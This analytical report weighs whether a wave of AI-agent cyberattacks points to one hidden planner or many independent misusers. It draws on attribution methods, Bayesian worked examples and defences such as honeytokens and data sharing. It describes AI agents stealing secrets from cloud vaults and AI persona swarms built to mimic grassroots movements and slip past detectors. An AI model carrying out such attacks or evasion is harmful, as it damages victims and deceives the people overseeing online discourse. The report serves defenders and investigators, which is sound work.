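Today's attack frameworks are not built to hide. Help Net Security reports that ARTEX does not conceal its activity by default, and that Microsoft found ARTEX's bursts of varied requests and rapid retries stand out in logs. At its peak, Storm-0940's password guessing produced 2,900 failed logins a minute. In another case, an AI agent went from searching GitHub for exposed secrets to taking data from a cloud vault in five minutes.

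Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in November 2026 that such tools "trade stealth for speed" and interact with almost everything they find. It warned that this may change once developers build frameworks with stealth in mind. Google observed the same thing and also expects more stealth. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months. These are forecasts, but the two organisations see different victims and both warn of stealthier tools.

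Stealth would probably make attacks less effective. TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* argues that the frameworks get results through persistence and volume, without needing new exploits. An agent that avoids attention by making fewer attempts should find fewer weaknesses, unless its model gets better at choosing which attempts to make.

A hidden planner can make as much noise as many independent misusers and be mistaken for them, so noise is not evidence against one. A hospital can tell from a burst of requests that an agent is attacking it, but if every ARTEX user produces similar bursts, nobody can tell from the burst whether the same operator attacked a bank the day before. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* describes two default text strings that ARTEX sometimes sends to the websites it visits. These strings identify the software but not the person using it.

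If frameworks become quieter, agencies will miss more incidents, and every test will have less data. For a while, a few quiet intrusions among many loud ones might stand out, but they could be the work of more skilled independent misusers.

For now, the noise AI agents make helps defenders who set traps. Ireland's cyber security centre expects fast-moving agents to run into honeypots (decoy systems) and tripwires, according to Help Net Security. Its British counterpart recommends honeytokens, such as fake passwords left where no legitimate user would look. An agency could plant a different fake password at each organisation. If one planted at a hospital then turned up in an attack on a bank, the two intrusions must be linked, whether through a shared operator or a sale of the password.

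Amazon's decoys have already produced better evidence of coordination than incident patterns. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that between 3 October and 5 November 2026, ARTEX agents sent requests containing their own campaign records to decoys that imitated services running language models. One campaign stole keys to AI models and used them to pay for the search for more keys. Another used live deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. Even if a planner makes its attacks look statistically ordinary, records leaked by its agents can reveal the coordination.

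### Swarms that imitate a crowd

The case that a single coordinator can imitate independent misusers is stronger for online influence. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes swarms of AI agents that have persistent identities, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, and adapt to the responses they get. Personas with different slang and posting rhythms could avoid the similarities that detectors look for, and Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to copy the statistical patterns of genuine grassroots movements.

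The third premise is nearly true of campaigns to fake a public consensus. The operator needs the accounts to look like many independent people, so imitating independence helps the plan. But the operator can't completely randomise the message, because the accounts have to push opinion in some direction. Schroeder and colleagues suggest watching for shifts in which separate accounts' narratives converge, though real people's views also converge after a big news story.

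Their article warns of pathways to harm that it describes as conditional, and it doesn't measure how well a swarm can escape detection. It cites an experiment by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli to suggest that groups of language-model agents may develop their own norms and then suddenly abandon them. If that happens in a swarm, the operator may struggle to keep up a disguise, and accounts that had looked unrelated could be exposed when their habits change at the same time. But agents belonging to different people might also develop common habits by interacting, and then look like a swarm even though nobody had planned one.

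The agents that attacked Hugging Face are the best real example of large-scale coordination between AI agents, and they needed tens of thousands of messages and still duplicated work. But they weren't trying to pass for unconnected attackers, so their inefficiency is only weak evidence that agents trying to do so would fail.

A controlled test would be more informative. Schroeder and colleagues propose releasing AI agents into simulated social networks to find out what detectors miss. An agency could run 100 such simulations, half with a coordinator and half with independent agents, and ask analysts to identify which were which. Guessing would get about 50 right. If the analysts got 75 right, their false-positive and false-negative rates would sum to about 0.5, far below the formal limit for a near-perfect imitator. The result would depend on how closely the simulated independent agents resembled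 real misusers, and whoever designed them would have only incomplete records to work from.

### Strangers who look like one group

Independent attackers can also be mistaken for a single coordinator, and this takes no skill on their part. In July 2025 Microsoft named three hacking groups, Linen Typhoon, Violet Typhoon and Storm-2603, that had been trying to exploit the same two flaws in its SharePoint software. According to The Record, all three had been trying since 7 July, a day before the fixes came out. An analyst who knew only the dates and the flaws would have had good reason to suspect one operator.

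Two attackers in the same network can look like one. While investigating an intrusion that involved Storm-2603, Microsoft's incident responders found signs of a second, unrelated attacker using different backdoors. The overlap had obscured how far the intrusion went. If the responders had attributed all the evidence to one attacker, later investigators could more easily have mistaken separate attackers for one again.

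It is easy to make the same error on a larger scale with ARTEX, because its appearance in many attacks can suggest a single culprit. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* cites a technology commentator who observed that nobody knows for sure who is behind the attacks, but the same AI tool shows up every time. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC attributes the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September to widely available frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of model access, and says the attackers are exploiting no new weaknesses. This accounts for the rise without a planner, although a planner could still be responsible for some of it.

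Some incidents that people attribute to a single AI-driven wave may not have involved AI at all. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) says that proving AI use in an attack remains difficult, and that one of its cases was unusual because the attacker had left the framework on a device.

Strangers can also pose as one group on purpose. An extortionist might sign a ransom note with a notorious gang's name to frighten the victim into paying sooner. If a fifth of unconnected extortionists would use that name, and a real gang member would reuse it 60% of the time, a shared signature has a likelihood ratio of only 3. Planted code, like the header in Olympic Destroyer, is a more elaborate form of this trick. Investigators can ask the writer of a new note to unlock a file that the gang encrypted at an earlier victim, which is harder to fake. A writer who can do this probably has some real connection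 to the gang, though they may have bought or stolen the key.

Mistaking independent users for one coordinated campaign can do harm online even when no operator intends the mistake. Activity in genuine grassroots movements often comes in bursts, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that people may falsely accuse real users of being bots to discredit them. They also think some operators may welcome exposure, because the news that a debate was full of fake accounts can spread as much confusion as the accounts did. A minister who announces a hidden AI planner based on a few clusters could therefore create the confusion such an operator wanted.

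## Combining the evidence into one judgement

A minister deciding whether to announce that a hidden planner is behind the incidents needs someone to combine the separate test results into one judgement and say how sure they are. Intelligence agencies and security companies do this all the time, but there is little evidence about which of their methods work.

### How professionals attribute an attack

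*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three layers. Technical analysts establish how the intruders got in and what they left behind. Operational analysts combine this with other information, such as the political context, and develop competing explanations. Senior analysts and leaders then judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows from each layer to the next, because logs may show which flaw an intruder used but rarely reveal a motive.

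Separating the layers discourages people from treating a lot of technical detail as the answer to a political question. Rid and Buchanan also want senior people to check each conclusion for weak assumptions and groupthink, and in serious cases to have a second team repeat the whole process. They developed the model from interviews, focus groups and published cases. In those cases, the most convincing evidence came from operators' mistakes. The cases show that attribution is possible, but not how often people who follow the model get it wrong.

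Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a more formal procedure in 2025. It has three levels.

| Level | What analysts need | What they can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Activity cluster | Usually two or more related events, and a written reason why the link is more than coincidence | The events seem to belong together |
| Temporary group | Normally six months of observation, with detailed matches in tools and infrastructure | One actor is responsible, identity unknown |
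| Named actor | Several reliable sources, and multiple items for each corner of the Diamond Model | A particular group is responsible |

Analysts grade the reliability of each source and the credibility of each piece of information separately. An internet address starts with a credibility grade of "doubtfully true", because unrelated services can share it. Analysts can raise that grade if, for example, they find the address written into malware that is contacting it. A review board checks the findings before a cluster moves up a level.

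The six-month wait reduces false merges of short-lived, opportunistic attacks, but it is much longer than some real campaigns. Vapor Panda's campaign against more than 200 organisations lasted 11 days. Unit 42 allows faster promotion when it has an exceptional amount of good data. The lowest level needs careful reading because events can qualify if they involve similar methods, hit the same industry or happen close together, and a common cause can produce all three without any coordination. Unit 42 explicitly distinguishes a cluster from a campaign, but a minister could easily miss the difference.

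The framework includes a worked example but no measured error rate. In the example, Unit 42 described the Bookworm malware in 2015, connected that activity in 2023 to a group it calls Stately Taurus, and completed the link between the group and the malware in 2025.

### Competing hypotheses

Analysts also need to guard against sticking to their first guess. The best-known method for this is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), devised by Richards Heuer of the CIA. Analysts list the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then mark how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation. They add up only the inconsistencies and rank the explanation with the fewest as the most likely. This makes them consider explanations they might have ignored and leaves a record that others can check.

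Experiments don't support the claim in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer's own account of the method (ACH), that it is "surprisingly effective" and "proven". In one, 50 British intelligence analysts estimated how likely a fictional detainee was to belong to each of four tribes, given the size of each tribe and 12 clues. Half of the analysts had trained in ACH and had to use it. This group judged the usefulness of the clues better than the other half did, but their probabilities were no more accurate. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. Across six experiments, ACH had little or no overall benefit.

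Simple arithmetic helped more. Scaling each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% reduced the average error by 35%, and averaging the scaled answers of all 50 analysts brought the reduction to 61%. Part of that gain comes from averaging itself, since averaging random numbers also reduced the error. But groups of two or three provided most of the benefit, so an agency could ask only three analysts to estimate separately and then average their answers.

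Dhami et al. (2019) point out that ACH departs from Bayes' rule when some explanations are initially much more probable than others. This flaw matters here because a single planner behind a national crime wave is initially very improbable.

### An invented quarter

Suppose an agency logs 400 AI-assisted frauds and intrusions in one quarter. The case and all its numbers are invented. Before looking at the evidence, the analysts put the odds that a single planner directed most of the incidents at 1 to 50. Their tests then give likelihood ratios of 1.5 for a shared tool, 2 for the timing and 8 for the low overlap between targets. If these findings are independent,

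posterior odds = 1/50 × 1.5 × 2 × 8 = 0.48

The probability of a planner has risen from 2% to about 32%, so the analysts should still think there probably isn't one.

ACH could easily rank the planner first because that hypothesis has fewer inconsistencies. All three findings are consistent with a planner, while the low overlap counts against independent misuse. The table does not account for the starting odds of 1 to 50.

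Investigators then discover that the incidents share a private controller. The analysts give this evidence a ratio of 40, far below the roughly 6,000 that a private controller might get in a comparison of two incidents, because it might belong to a service with many customers. The odds become 0.48 × 40, or about 19 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

Rid and Buchanan would probably distrust this calculation. They argue that no technical routine can quantify attribution, and that formal notation can hide a lack of insight. Their objection is fair, because the 95% looks like a measurement but comes from five guesses. The calculation is more useful for finding which guesses most affect the result. In *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer similarly advises analysts to ask whether different assumptions would lead to different conclusions.

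### Changing the guesses

Timing and target overlap may be partly the same evidence. Suppose a criminal market releases stolen passwords in weekly batches and sells each one to a single buyer. Attacks will come in bursts and few victims will appear twice, even though nobody is coordinating the attacks.

For example, suppose a planner would produce bursts in 80% of quarters and low overlap in 80%, independently of each other. Unconnected attackers would produce bursts in 40% of quarters and low overlap in 10%, which gives the ratios of 2 and 8. But if they produce low overlap in 20% of the quarters that have bursts, then once the analysts have counted the bursts, the ratio for low overlap is only 0.8/0.2, or 4. The combined ratio is therefore 2 × 4 = 8 instead of 2 × 8 = 16.

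The table shows the probability of a planner with and without this correction, for three different priors.

| Prior odds | Patterns only, independent | Patterns only, corrected | With controller, independent | With controller, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 71% | 55% | 99% | 98% |
| 1 to 50 | 32% | 19% | 95% | 91% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 2% | 1% | 49% | 32% |

The prior matters more than the correction, even once the controller is known.

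The tool and the controller also overlap as evidence. Everyone who works through one ARTEX controller is using ARTEX, so a calculation that includes the controller should leave out the ratio of 1.5 for the tool. With a prior of 1 to 50, leaving it out lowers the corrected figure from 91% to 86%.

A bigger problem is that the odds lump all the rival explanations together. Suppose the 50 consists of 40 for independent misuse and 10 for the password market. If the market makes the three patterns 18 times as probable as independent misuse does, compared with 24 times for a planner, the weights are:

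- planner: 1 × 24 = 24
- independent misuse: 40 × 1 = 40
- password market: 10 × 18 = 180

The probability of a planner is then 24/244, or about 10%, and the market is the leading explanation. If the market's customers are no more likely than other strangers to share a controller, finding a shared one raises the probability of a planner to 81%. If the market also rents out the controller, so that a shared one is just as probable as under a planner, the probability rises only to 12%. Finding out who can use the controller is therefore more useful than refining any of the pattern tests.

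### If only a fifth share the controller

If the controller is behind only 80 of the 400 incidents, it is still good evidence that one operator ran those 80. But it is weak evidence about the other 320, because a single campaign commonly occurs alongside misuse by many unrelated people. If the analysts multiplied the odds for the whole quarter by 40, they could wrongly attribute up to 320 incidents to the campaign.

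They also need to know how many incidents investigators could check. If investigators checked all 400, most of the attacks didn't come through that controller. If only 100 victims had usable network records and 80 of those share the controller, many of the other 300 attacks may well have come through it too.

The analysts should then repeat the pattern tests without the 80 incidents in the campaign, which form only 3,160 of the 79,800 possible pairs, or 4%. If unconnected attackers would produce 20 pairs with the same target, the analysts should expect fewer than one of those pairs within the campaign, about six between the campaign and the other incidents, and about 13 among the other 320. If the file has hardly any repeated targets, most of those 13 pairs are missing, and the campaign's controller doesn't explain their absence.

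If patching explains the missing repeats, the odds that a single planner directed the other 320 are about 1/50 × 1.5 × 2, or 6%. If nothing explains them and the other ratios stay the same, the figure is still 32%. Both figures may be slightly low, because an operator who ran 80 attacks from one server might have run more from another.

The minister should hear two judgements in this case. Unit 42 follows the American intelligence community's standard for wording them, which ties phrases to ranges of probability. "Unlikely" means 20% to 45%, for example, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Confidence is a separate matter, since it describes how good the evidence behind the estimate is. The agency might write:

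> One operator very likely ran the 80 incidents that share a controller. A single operator is unlikely to have directed most of the other 320. We have low confidence in the second judgement because we don't know why so few targets were attacked twice.

### When the prior is wrong

In February 1998, intruders broke into American military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some of the traffic passed through the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. Investigators instead traced the intrusions, known as Solar Sunrise, to two teenagers in California and a third in Israel.

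The crisis was only a weak reason to consider Iraq. If hobbyists were getting into military computers in half of all months, an intrusion during a month of crisis was at most twice as likely with an Iraqi operation as without one.

Still, it was sensible to suspect a state. Another set of intrusions, Moonlight Maze, came to light the same year. Rid and Buchanan report that investigators combined the technical evidence with intercepted communications, human sources and even old overhead images of suspected buildings, and attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

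Many people made a similar mistake in October 2016, when they suspected a state of attacking Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites. The attack made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach less than three weeks before an American presidential election. But the attackers had used a version of Mirai, software for hijacking devices such as cameras, and its code was already public. In 2020 a person who had been a minor at the time pleaded guilty. According to the American Justice Department, the attack was meant to knock Sony's PlayStation Network offline.

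A few people with a free tool were able to cause the disruption, though its size had made a state seem likely. Free AI attack frameworks make the scale of an attack an even poorer guide to the size of the organisation behind it.

People with different priors can also draw conflicting conclusions from the same evidence. When bots posted in support of Linda Reynolds in 2024, some X users decided that she had paid for them, while many headlines suggested a foreign state was responsible. Thomas describes how a small left-wing outlet offered $5,000 for proof of who was "coordinating and paying for" the posts. The outlet assumed that somebody had paid for them.

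### Acting before the answer is clear

An agency doesn't have to settle the question before it acts, because different actions need different levels of certainty. An action is worthwhile if the probability of a single planner is above

harm of acting needlessly / (harm of acting needlessly + harm of failing to act)

The harms in this table are again invented.

| Action | Harm of acting needlessly | Harm of failing to act | Threshold |
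|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve all logs and search them for the controller | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Have one team review all 400 cases | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Move most investigators to the hunt for one operator | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Retaliate against a state | 20 | 1 | 95% |

Based on the patterns alone, the agency should preserve the logs, and the joint review is nearly worthwhile even at the corrected figure of 19%. Most of the harm from a false split comes from skipping these low-effort steps, because the operator keeps the stolen access and can use it again. Most of the harm from a false merge comes from the actions at the bottom of the table. Unit 42 also warns that wrongly naming a group can lead defenders to spend money on the wrong protections.

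Even a 95% probability that one planner is behind the attacks doesn't justify retaliating against a state, because the planner may not work for the state that analysts suspect. If they are 95% sure that there is one planner, and 80% sure that such a planner would be working for that state, they should be only 76% sure that the state is behind the attacks.

Some measures make sense whether there is one planner or hundreds of misusers:

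- Employers and banks can confirm every change of payment details by calling a number they already had.
- Organisations can fix the known flaws, replace stolen passwords and limit what any one password opens.
- Hospitals that take each other's emergency patients can stop sharing logins and suppliers where possible.
- AI providers can close down resellers of illegal access, which would hamper strangers and might expose a planner hiding among them.
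- Every victim can keep its logs, including those of failed attempts, and plant its own fake password.

The last of these also collects evidence that could link incidents.

### Whose data could settle it

Rid and Buchanan argue that states with capable intelligence agencies are best placed to attribute sophisticated attacks because they have the widest "aperture", intelligence officers' term for the range of sources an investigation can draw on. In a wave of AI-run incidents, though, private parties hold much of the decisive evidence.

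| Holder | What to contribute | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| AI providers | Accounts, payment details and repeated instructions | Whether one customer directed attacks on several victims |
| Hosting companies | Who rented each server and which keys unlock it | Whether a controller had one user or many |
| Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges | Where the stolen money went | Whether separate frauds paid the same people |
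| Victims | Full logs with exact times | Whether lessons from one incident reached the next |
| Security companies | Controller addresses and malware settings | Whether groups with different names are the same |

Analysts need to share the underlying items, not just group names. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers and their methods, notes that different organisations' definitions of a group may only partly overlap. Analysts also have to count each original finding once, so five reports that rely on the same platform's finding contribute one likelihood ratio, not five. Thomas observes that credible attributions of social media operations mostly come from platforms or law enforcement, and that other researchers then refer back to them.

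Companies can compare some items without exposing their customers. Each company converts its items into hashes, codes that are always the same for the same input, and a central body looks for matches. This works well for long random keys but does little to protect IPv4 internet addresses, because anyone can hash all of the roughly four billion possible addresses and find the one that matches.

The agency can work out beforehand whether a search is worth doing. Suppose the same AI account would be behind several incidents 60% of the time if there were a planner, and 2% of the time under the other explanations. The patterns alone put the probability of a planner at 32%. A match would raise it to about 94%, and a thorough search without a match would lower it to about 16%. The search is worth doing because either result could change what the agency does.

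Publishing part of the evidence can also be a test. After the security company Mandiant exposed a Chinese group it called APT1 in 2013, the activity it described stopped for 41 days, according to Rid and Buchanan. They also describe two operations that disappeared after Kaspersky wrote about them, even though Kaspersky hadn't named a suspect. If the agency published details of the controller, it could watch whether incidents outside the known 80 stopped too. The same cautions would apply as after a shutdown.

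### Reasons to give up the idea of a planner

Before the new data arrive, the analysts should write down what would change their minds. The case for a single campaign would weaken most if the controller turned out to be a rented service whose customers give it unrelated instructions. If that discovery cut the controller's likelihood ratio from 40 to 2, the corrected probability would fall from 91% back to 32%.

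The analysts should also drop the ratio for low overlap if they find evidence in victims' logs that patching prevented repeat break-ins. Arrests could be more conclusive. If police caught a dozen people who between them had carried out most of the incidents, and found no contact among them and no common employer, there would be little reason left to suspect a planner.

A normal amount of overlap would be less decisive, because some planners are inefficient. Rid and Buchanan note that repeated attacks on a target the attackers have already breached may indicate a large organisation with confused instructions. Such repetition would be strong evidence against coordination by an AI system that assigns each target once, but much weaker evidence against coordination by a badly run government office.

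The analysts can't defend the single-planner explanation by saying that a clever planner would have hidden the evidence, because missing evidence that is equally likely under both explanations doesn't change the odds. After enough searches that should have found something have failed, the agency should close the inquiry into a planner behind all 400 incidents. It can still pursue the operator of the 80 incidents that share a controller.
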